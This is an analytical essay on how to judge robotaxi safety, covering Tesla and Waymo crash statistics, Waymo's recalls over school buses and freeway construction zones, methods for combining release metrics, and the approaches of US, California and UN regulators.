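The newest figures are more informative. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, an article on an Italian technology site, summarises a Tesla report covering 3.1 million driverless miles from January to mid-October 2026. Tesla lists no injuries or airbag deployments, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is fair, a fleet with the human crash rate would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes. By the rule of three, Tesla's injury crash rate would be at least 67 percent below the human one.

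Tesla supplied the data for both sides of this comparison, and it withholds its crash descriptions from the federal database as confidential. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article drafted with AI, reports that the 3.1 million miles exclude driving with safety monitors and that the median speed before Tesla's robotaxi crashes was 1 mph. That low speed could reflect careful driving, easy conditions or both. NHTSA is also looking into reports that Tesla's cars broke speed limits near schools. None of those incidents injured anyone, so they wouldn't affect an injury rate.

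These figures are also not enough to rank Tesla against Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would average about two in 3.1 million miles, and would have about a one-in-eight chance of having none.

### What one company can settle

Waymo's record refutes the strictest form of the claim, that every system the public compares with human drivers will end up about as safe as they are. It doesn't show that the comparison made Waymo safe, or that the comparison is harmless for other companies.

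Waymo has never used the average human crash rate as its only standard. Its release decisions also draw on comparisons with an attentive reference driver and on criteria unrelated to average human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, all of them at Waymo, write that a crash rate below that of the general population does not by itself establish that a system is free of unreasonable risk. A company that accepted the human average as its pass mark and had no stricter test would be a fairer test of the claim that systems settle at human level. Waymo's results are weak evidence of how such a company would do.

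The evidence is also selective. Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage, and programmes that have a terrible crash may close before building up a long record. Both effects would make the known crash rates lower than those of the industry as a whole. A developer whose crash rate had stalled at the human level could be operating today without outsiders being able to tell.

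Requiring every company to report its miles would fix much of this. Teoh and colleagues recommend breaking the miles down by month, place and whether a human was supervising. This would also let researchers follow each company's rate over time without subtracting one cumulative total from another. Waymo supports better reporting requirements. The industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled in Congress, according to Axios.

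## Why can a system with a low crash rate still fail unexpectedly?

A crash rate combines all kinds of crashes, so a system can cause crashes that no human driver would and still have a much lower total. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, while an automated system has 0.6 of the familiar kinds and 0.1 of a new kind, such as driving into an open trench. The system's total of 0.7 is 82.5 percent below the human rate. Without the new kind, the reduction would be 85 percent, so the new crashes barely change it.

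At 17 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's recent pace, this fleet would have a crash of the new kind about every two and a half weeks. Analysts would soon notice these crashes if they counted them separately. With only the total, they would need about a billion miles, or five years of driving, at each rate to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 0.6 to 0.7 crashes per million miles.

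An average can also hide the fact that a computer driver makes its car more dangerous than a human driver would. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet with a death rate 10 percent below the human one, entirely because all its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. The same cars would be safer still with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. It probably explains little of Waymo's lead over human drivers, since Swiss Re found almost as large a lead when it compared Waymo with drivers of newer cars.

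### Mistakes that people don't make

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman describes what the robotaxi did. It had accelerated towards the pedestrian, who was in a crosswalk, as had the human driver beside it. Its sensors registered the first collision, but it did not respond until the pedestrian was in its own lane, and it hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed. It stopped briefly, then started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

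Koopman thinks an inattentive human might have done about as badly as the Cruise car up to the moment of impact, but any reasonable driver would have remembered that somebody was under the car and not moved it. Cruise had claimed a much lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, but the California Assembly Transportation Committee records that the company still lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing in the state.

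A crash rate counts one crash whether the car stays still afterwards or drives away. Comparing the car with a reference driver would probably not have revealed the problem either, because such tests score whether a collision happens and how severe the impact is. Cruise might have found the problem by testing what the car does in the minute after an impact, with a dummy lying where the sensors can't detect it. The measure would be the share of test runs in which the car stays still and alerts someone. NHTSA is asking about Waymo's post-impact behaviour in its investigation of the Santa Monica crash.

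In a Waymo crash on 8 May 2026, the car also stopped responding to something important once its sensors lost track of it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's recall filing, reports that the car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

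Human drivers rarely crash this way, so records of human crashes contain few examples to replay. Engineers have to invent the test, for instance by hiding the officer for a few seconds and checking whether the car still obeys the last signal. Some of Waymo's earlier recalls also involved tasks that people rarely find difficult. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) lists one recall over predicting how a towed vehicle would move and another over responding to poles.

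### One error in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but all the cars in a robotaxi fleet can have the same software fault. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on any given day. If the cars get stuck independently, about three do so each day, and more than ten do so on the same day only about once in nine years. If a single shared fault is responsible, the average is still three a day, but no cars get stuck on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 3,000 get stuck at once on the remaining day, which can block a city.

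Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses because they shared a fault. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded in. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the school bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

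Waymo deployed that release broadly in mid-September and finished installing a fix on all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it covered up to 18 million miles with the fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

The best early warning would have been the share of stopped-bus encounters in which the car waits until the end. Waymo evidently tracked something like this, because its engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in bus passes, but the release was already on the road. Running the old and new versions through the same simulated encounters could have shown the change before release. If the new version passed one stopped bus in 100, for example, 300 varied encounters would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one pass. Testing the prediction method by itself might have missed the fault,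 which appeared only when the new predictions interacted with an old rule.

### The San Francisco power cut

An outside event can also make many automated cars fail at once. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that a large power outage affecting traffic signals, or an overloaded mobile network, could do this. In December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

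Millions of miles driven on ordinary days provide little evidence about how a fleet will behave in a power cut. The relevant sample size is closer to the number of power cuts the fleet has experienced than to the number of miles it has driven. If a fleet had gone through five power cuts without jamming, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its chance of jamming in the next one would still be 45 percent.

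Remote assistance can let a local problem spread through a fleet. Suppose 1,200 cars each need one minute of help from remote staff every five hours. On average, four cars need help at any moment. If traffic lights go out and every car then needs a minute of help every ten minutes, the average rises to 120, which is more than a team sized for normal days can handle. Cars waiting for help then block junctions, which delays other cars and could lead to more requests.

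A crash rate wouldn't reveal in advance that a power cut could leave cars stuck across a city, and it might even improve while they stand still. One of Waymo's release criteria covers how often a car stops where it should not, but an average over normal driving would barely reflect a city-wide failure. A better test would simulate a power cut across the whole service area and measure how many cars clear the junctions and the longest wait for remote help.

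### Harm without a collision

By early December 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's letter, which says one car passed "while the student was still in the road". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) notes that Atlanta's schools had reported another six cases since May. The cars hit no one in these 25 cases, so the illegal passes did not raise Waymo's crash rate.

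Twenty-five passes without an injury are weak evidence that passing is safe. Even if 11 percent of such passes injured someone, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no injuries in 25. The true risk is probably much lower. Waymo says the cars' sensors and collision avoidance still worked while they passed, whereas a driver looking at a phone may not be watching the road at all. But children crossing in front of a school bus rely on traffic staying still, and an injury count doesn't show the danger to them until one is hurt.

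Robotaxis can also harm people they never come near. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked first responders' vehicles in San Francisco. If a blocked ambulance reaches a patient too late, the harm appears in hospital records but not in federal crash data. A fire department could measure this problem by recording how many minutes robotaxis delay its crews and dividing the total by the miles the fleet drives in the city.

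California has started to regulate such cases directly. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes restricted zones for public-safety incidents. Automated vehicles may not enter a zone during the incident, and any already inside must leave. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the rule. The rules also require companies to report more data.

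### Freeways and floods

In November 2025, Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its main comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even a serious freeway crash wouldn't change the 82 percent figure.

Including freeways in the overall crash rate would do little to show their risk while they make up a small share of the miles driven. Suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles on familiar roads and 6 on a new type of road where it does 1 percent of its driving. Its overall rate is 0.65, only 9 percent higher than on familiar roads, even though injury crashes are ten times as frequent on the new roads.

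The first known problems were in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones a total of six times on 11 and 19 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled the software on 3,871 cars. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days, as one might expect when many cars with the same fault meet the same conditions.

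The Arizona Daily Star checked the federal crash data and found no Waymo incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. The recall report lists six such incidents, but they aren't in the crash data because none of the cars crashed.

Measuring the share of encountered closures that the cars entered would have shown the problem sooner. Waymo could have done this in simulation, and on real freeways with safety drivers aboard, before carrying passengers. Waymo knew of the general risk before the launch. Baron reports that one of its engineering directors said then that construction could be different on freeways and that the higher speeds would make collisions more severe.

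Waymo blames the Bay Area entries on software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software misjudged priorities, a sensible rule overrode a more important one, as with the school buses. The same may have happened on 20 April, when a car entered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

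That car would have scored perfectly on a test of detection alone. To find the fault, engineers had to check whether it stopped on fast roads as well as slow ones, because Waymo's report limits the defect to higher-speed roads.

### Can a lower total put some people at greater risk?

Koopman and Widen argue that people may reject a safer fleet because of who gets hurt and how. In one of their examples, traffic deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but automated cars rolling through stop signs cause all the remaining deaths.

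These examples raise different objections. The first fleet has transferred risk to children, because it kills far more of them at school buses than human drivers do. The objection to the second is that, even if it made every group of pedestrians safer, the company could easily have prevented the remaining deaths by making its cars obey the law.

Waymo's figures show no transfer of risk to pedestrians or cyclists as a whole:

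| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range, from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

Pedestrians have benefited more than average. They are involved in about 9 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but only 4 percent of Waymo's. A larger share wouldn't by itself mean a greater risk. For example, Waymo has only about half as many front-to-rear crashes as expected from human drivers, but they make up a much larger share of its total than of the human total.

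The same figures limit how much the risk to any large group of pedestrians could have increased. For example, if a tenth of the 93 expected crashes, or about nine, would have injured children, then children's risk would not have increased even if all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes involved them.

Crash counts provide very little evidence about the risk to smaller groups. Koopman and Widen list road workers and people with mobility or sensory disabilities among the groups that might be especially vulnerable. If human drivers would injure one road worker on average over the same miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have a 37 percent chance of injuring none. A fleet three times as dangerous would still have a 5 percent chance of injuring none.

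The comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't cover freeway workers. Waymo's construction-zone failures endangered these workers, among others, and its school bus failures endangered children, though no injuries have been reported so far. This is not enough to show that either group is worse off than it would be with human drivers, who also enter work zones and pass school buses. To find out, researchers would need to know how often human drivers do these things per bus or work zone encountered.

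### Do fleet-wide fixes work?

The usual reply to these cases is that a company can correct a mistake in every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Waymo decided on its school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 and had installed it in all the affected cars 18 days later. Baron also describes a federal investigation that began in May 2024 after 22 reports of unexpected behaviour or possible traffic violations, including 17 collisions. The investigation ended after Waymo updated its software.

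If fixes work, new kinds of failure may cause few injuries compared with the number the fleet prevents. In the opening example, the new kind of crash happens 0.1 times per million miles. If the company fixes the fault after 18 million miles, about as long as the school-bus fault lasted, the fault will have caused about two injury crashes. Human drivers would have had 72 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 13 for the fleet. This is the best argument against taking a fleet off the road for every new fault.

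It depends on three things, though. The fault must not cause many severe crashes before anyone notices, the company must find the cause quickly, and the first fix must work. Several of Waymo's did not end the problem:

| Problem | Fix | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | Software update, November 2025 | Most of the incidents that NHTSA is reviewing |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Operational measures, April 2026 | Seven cars entered construction lanes on 18 May |
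| Entering closed freeway lanes | Software update, June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
| Entering flooded roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, from April 2026 | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Ignoring a traffic officer who is out of view | Software update, September to November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

After the school-bus update, Waymo's chief safety officer told reporters that its cars now did "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). About a month later, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents,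 the car was the first vehicle to stop, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop. A system can evidently beat human drivers at stopping for school buses and still do it badly, so the human rate would be a poor standard for judging whether the fix was good enough. Yet Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses when it decided on the recall.

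The Austin case also shows that a fix can work as intended without ending the problem. The update stopped the software from prioritizing a bus's progress over waiting for it, but it couldn't stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Atlanta's reports began in May 2025, months before the faulty release, so the failures may have had other causes too. The freeway failures also varied, since the Phoenix cars missed closure signs and the Bay Area cars drove between cones. Fixing one cause can therefore leave children and road workers in danger from others.

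In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus fix had worked. The probe covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour considerably and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but police can't issue citations for illegal passes that nobody reports. Cameras on the buses' stop arms would give a more complete count of these passes.

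The freeway fix was less successful. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with software meant to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers present, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes, and it was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway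 lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo said its cars had caused no injuries or collisions when they entered construction zones. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. The state still banned the cars from freeways, based on evidence that a crash rate doesn't include.

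Waymo can install a fix in days, but confirming that it works takes longer, especially when the situation it addresses is rare. Education Week (2026) quotes the company as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If 3,000 of those involved a stopped bus, ten weeks without a car passing one would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. Closed freeway lanes are probably much rarer. If the fleet met 100 a week, collecting the same evidence would take nearly six years, so Waymo would have to rely mainly on simulated closures and test drives with a human at the wheel.

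## Which set of metrics should decide whether a system may drive?

A company has to decide whether to release a new software version based on many measures, including a predicted crash rate, results from simulated emergencies and counts of broken traffic laws. New versions seldom improve on every measure, so the decision depends on how the company combines them.

### Three ways to combine measures

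A company can combine its measures in a weighted sum, multiplying each by a number that reflects its importance and adding the results. It can also set a minimum requirement for each measure and reject any version that misses one, however well it does on the others. A third option is to rank the measures by priority, compare versions on the most important one, and use the next only to break a tie.

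The three methods can pick different winners from the same results, as in this invented example:

| Invented version | Serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles | Other injury crashes per 100 million miles | Illegal passes per 1,000 stopped school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 50 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 90 | 3 |

Suppose the company releases the system with the lowest weighted sum, counting 10 points for each serious crash, 1 for each other injury crash and 1 for each illegal pass in the table. A scores 20 + 40 + 8 = 68, B scores 80.5 and C scores 103, so the company releases A. If it instead allows at most 4 serious crashes, 60 other injury crashes and 1 illegal pass, only B qualifies. If it ranks serious crashes first, it releases C.

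Version A illegally passes stopped school buses 16 times as often as B, but the weighted sum still ranks A ahead because A crashes less. If each illegal pass were weighted above about 2.7 points, B would rank ahead. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the outcome, and no experiment can show which weight is right.

Version C has one fewer serious crash than A but 50 more lesser ones. A strict ranking would put C first even if it had 5,000 more lesser ones. It would also make many release decisions depend on chance, because no company can tell beforehand whether a version will have one serious crash or two in 100 million miles.

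A drawback of minimum requirements in this example is that B has more crashes of both kinds than A. They also reject a version that narrowly misses a limit, and they give no credit for doing better than required. When several versions pass, the company needs another rule to choose between them, most obviously a weighted sum. NAVSIM's PDM score combines minimum requirements and a weighted sum in a similar way.

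Minimum requirements followed by a weighted sum are probably the best combination for release decisions. The requirements suit faults that a company can fix without making much else worse, such as passing school buses. Weights suit trade-offs, such as braking earlier when that leads to more rear-end bumps. Ranking makes most sense between harms that differ enormously. Germany's ethics commission put human life ahead of damage to animals and property, according to Koopman and Widen's summary of its rules. Under such a ranking, preventing any amount of property damage would not justify a death.

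Industry standards differ on whether to limit each risk separately or the total risk. ISO 26262 is a standard for preventing harm from malfunctions in road vehicles. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), carmakers who use it in practice examine one hazard at a time and treat the car as safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

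A limit on each hazard can still allow a high total crash rate. If the limit is 0.01 injury crashes per million miles for each hazard, a car with 500 hazards just under the limit would have nearly 5 injury crashes per million miles, more than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. If there is only a limit on the total, one easily preventable hazard could cause most of the crashes it allows.

### How Waymo decides on a release

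Waymo reviews a system's readiness before it deploys safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces a new type of vehicle, according to Waymo's own summary. These are the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025:

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | The causes of each hazard, rated by likelihood and worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
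| Verification and validation | Whether each engineering requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start, scored against a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers and with earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops and slowing, stranded cars, and delays to other vehicles |
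| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and rates of violations in real or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios likely to cause bad injuries, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each software bug, judged by the worst it could plausibly do |
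| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, with deadlines for closing the larger ones |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet on the road, with the power to suspend service |

Some criteria combine sums and limits. Waymo compares its system with a reference driver in each simulated conflict, and the system does better, worse, or about the same. Waymo adds up these results within each group of similar scenarios, and the system must reach a minimum score set for each group. A good result can therefore make up for a bad one in the same group, but not for a failing score in another.

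At Waymo, each criterion has an owner who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. The Safety Board makes the final decision and also approves the targets before each evaluation begins.

The board uses judgement to combine the twelve results, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up such different risks in a fully quantitative way. No criterion outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) says that a missed target delays approval and triggers immediate action. The two accounts are consistent if a missed target makes the board stop and investigate but does not automatically block the release.

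The board can use its judgement to act on a danger that nobody wrote a limit for, but it can also use it to excuse a missed target when a launch date is close. Setting targets beforehand makes missed targets harder to excuse, but Waymo sets the targets, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Since it doesn't publish the targets, outsiders can't tell how often it approves a release that missed one.

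Waymo's safety case is meant to check this process. It explains why each criterion is reasonable and gives evidence that Waymo's methods can apply it. A team separate from the owners writes it and another reviewer looks for bias, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses presumably went through this kind of review.

### When is a risk unreasonable?

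Waymo defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from ISO 26262. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

A system can cause less total harm than the average driver and still have a single hazard that makes it unreasonably risky. If a company knew that its cars might drive off with an injured person underneath, as the Cruise car did, releasing them without a fix would be unreasonable, no matter how low their crash rate was. Favarò and colleagues therefore combine criteria for overall rates with criteria for single events.

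The definition also covers more than driving. Favarò and colleagues separate hazards into those built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement, those in its driving behaviour, and those in the service around it, which includes remote assistance. A process that lets a remote assistant wrongly clear a car to pass a school bus could therefore be an unreasonable risk, even if the software perfectly follows the instructions it receives.

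The definition is weak because it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means in it. A human crash rate has the advantage that the company can't choose it freely, even if it can influence the benchmark.

Regulators tend to rely on the human comparison for this reason. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examines UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline for deciding which risks to accept. The EU's rules mention accident statistics as an example, but according to the review, it is unclear how developers should handle in practice anything those statistics leave out.

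### How much better than a human driver?

The best-known case for a lenient threshold is *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the research organisation RAND that modelled American road deaths under different release policies. One policy allowed automated cars to be sold once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, while the others waited until the cars were 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model compared 500 scenarios, which varied in how the cars were introduced, adopted and improved.

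Over 15 years, early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the number of lives saved in the thousands over that period and possibly in the hundreds of thousands over 30 years. In the long term, waiting led to about the same number of deaths at best, and to more than half a million additional deaths in some scenarios. Half a million is nearly half of the road deaths the US would have in 30 years at about 36,000 a year, so those scenarios must assume that automated cars take over a large share of the driving.

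A simpler, invented model shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose automated cars take over driving that would cause 200 deaths a year with human drivers. If a company releases the cars when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, they save 20 lives a year for ten years, then become 90 percent safer and save 180 a year. A company that waits until its cars are 90 percent safer has no fleet to learn from, so it takes 15 years to reach that level. The first row below gives the totals over 20 years, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

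| Assumption | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the road speeds up learning by five years | 2,000 | 900 |
| Simulation and testing teach just as much | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| The early cars are really 10 percent more dangerous than people | 1,600 | 900 |
| A scandal takes the early cars off the road in year 5, and they return in year 18 at 90 percent safer | 460 | 900 |

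Most of the 1,100 extra lives saved in the first row come from learning faster, and only 200 come from the cars being slightly safer during the first ten years. If companies can learn as much from simulation and supervised driving, early release has only a small advantage, and one serious scandal could reverse it. Single crashes helped to end the Uber and Cruise programmes.

In the third row, early release saves more lives overall but kills 200 extra people in the first ten years. Koopman and Widen object that such a policy puts today's road users at risk to benefit future ones, and that the future benefit may never arrive. Someone who cares only about the total number of lives saved can accept this, but many people would not agree to be among the 200 killed.

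Kalra and Groves avoid this problem by assuming that the cars are 10 percent safer at release. But confirming such a small difference in deaths would take about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or 250 years of driving at Waymo's recent pace. A company would have to predict the death rate from simulations and less severe crashes instead.

If the prediction could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, cars predicted to be 10 percent safer than human drivers might be 35 percent more dangerous. To be confident that its cars are no worse than human drivers, the company would need a predicted death rate at least a third below the human one. Even people who would accept a small improvement should therefore ask for a much larger predicted one.

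The public may want an even larger margin. Koopman and Widen cite research from 2018 that found people might tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but put the broadly acceptable level at a hundred times as safe.

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, takes the more lenient side. Its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* calls for "progress, not perfection" and for judging the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". This is a good argument against banning a fleet for one bad crash, but it's less persuasive about repeated entries into closed freeway lanes, which the crash rate doesn't count.

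Regulators can avoid much of this dispute while a fleet is small. In 10 million miles, cars that matched human drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths on average, but about 38 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark. If the cars were twice as dangerous, they would still cause only 0.2 deaths on average, but the extra injury crashes would make the problem obvious. A regulator could therefore accept weaker evidence for a small fleet and require stronger evidence as it permits more miles. Kalra and Groves' question would then apply mostly to the later decision to allow wide deployment.

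Waymo has passed the 75 percent mark for injury crashes but not the 90 percent mark, and it has not yet driven enough miles to test either mark for deaths. The dispute now matters most for companies that have just begun driverless service, whose cars could plausibly be anywhere from slightly less safe than human drivers to much safer.

### Making the tests harder to game

Engineers will try to meet whatever threshold a regulator chooses, and some of their changes will raise the score without making the car safer. One protection is to keep a set of test scenarios out of training and away from the engineers who tune the software. A model trained on a scenario can do well by learning the right response to that scenario alone.

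A hidden test also becomes less reliable each time a company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions each have a 5 percent chance of crashing in a simulated emergency. The company runs each one through 1,000 emergencies and keeps the version with the fewest crashes. By luck alone, that version will typically have crashed in about 3.7 percent of them, but it will crash in about 5 percent of new ones. A company should therefore save its hidden tests for final decisions and replace them regularly. Events the fleet recorded after training ended are a good source of new tests.

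None of Waymo's twelve published criteria requires a test on hidden scenarios, though the company may use one. Hidden scenarios can't reveal a mistake in the simulator that runs them. Because Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic share an underlying model, closed-track tests and supervised drives on real roads are especially valuable.

Separate limits for each crash type and category of road user prevent a company from offsetting harm to one group with benefits to another. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher who imagines a system that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The system would save 900 lives overall but fail under a limit on pedestrian deaths. A European Commission report they cite would set such a limit for every category of road user. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends comparing major and minor injuries as well as deaths,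 and checking whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

Where incidents happen can also matter. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and Koopman and Widen note that 11 of them were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. That may be partly because emergency crews are called there so often, which is also why delays there could do more harm.

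With too many limits, a safe system is likely to miss at least one by chance. If it has a 5 percent chance of missing each of 20 independent limits, it will miss at least one 64 percent of the time. If the company may choose the limits after seeing the results, it can leave out the ones its system missed. It's better to set a few important limits beforehand and to respond to a narrow miss by collecting more data.

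Independent evaluators could choose scenarios that the developer hasn't seen and decide whether its targets are strict enough. To do this properly, they would need to see failed test runs as well as the finished safety case. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern that safety cases tend to highlight favourable evidence. Waymo tries to reduce this bias by publishing its methods and separating its internal teams, but an outside evaluator would have less reason to want the release to succeed.

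The last protection is to agree, before a release, on results that would reverse it. For example, a company might predict ten injury crashes in the first 17 million miles, about a month of Waymo's recent driving, and promise to withdraw the version if there are 17 or more. If the prediction is right, the company has less than a 3 percent chance of withdrawing the version by mistake. If the true crash rate is twice as high as predicted, it has a 78 percent chance of catching the problem within the month.

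A count like this is too slow for rare and severe faults, where a single event should be enough to stop the fleet. Waymo's field safety programme can suspend all or part of the service, but the company again makes the decision. A regulator with the same power is a stronger protection, provided it receives the data in time.

### What regulators require

The UN's new rules would make much of this process compulsory. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers would need a safety management system and a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Under the parallel Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting on it after release.

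Countries that apply the UN regulation would recognise each other's approvals. The regulation isn't in force yet because the six-month objection period in the UN notification runs until late January 2027. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes them as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

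The United States does not belong to the treaty behind the UN regulation, and its regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after a vehicle is released. As Koopman and Widen explained in 2024, federal safety standards consist of tests for specific features, mainly of conventional vehicles. NHTSA can also investigate a defect that poses an unreasonable risk and require a recall. It has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall, so a low crash rate does not protect a vehicle from recall. In effect, NHTSA applies minimum requirements, often without setting them in advance.

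California requires approval before release. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions a company's driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. When the DMV approved an expansion in March 2025, Waymo had to submit a revised passenger safety plan to the commission. The DMV approved a further expansion on 21 November 2025, according to a later Waymo filing.

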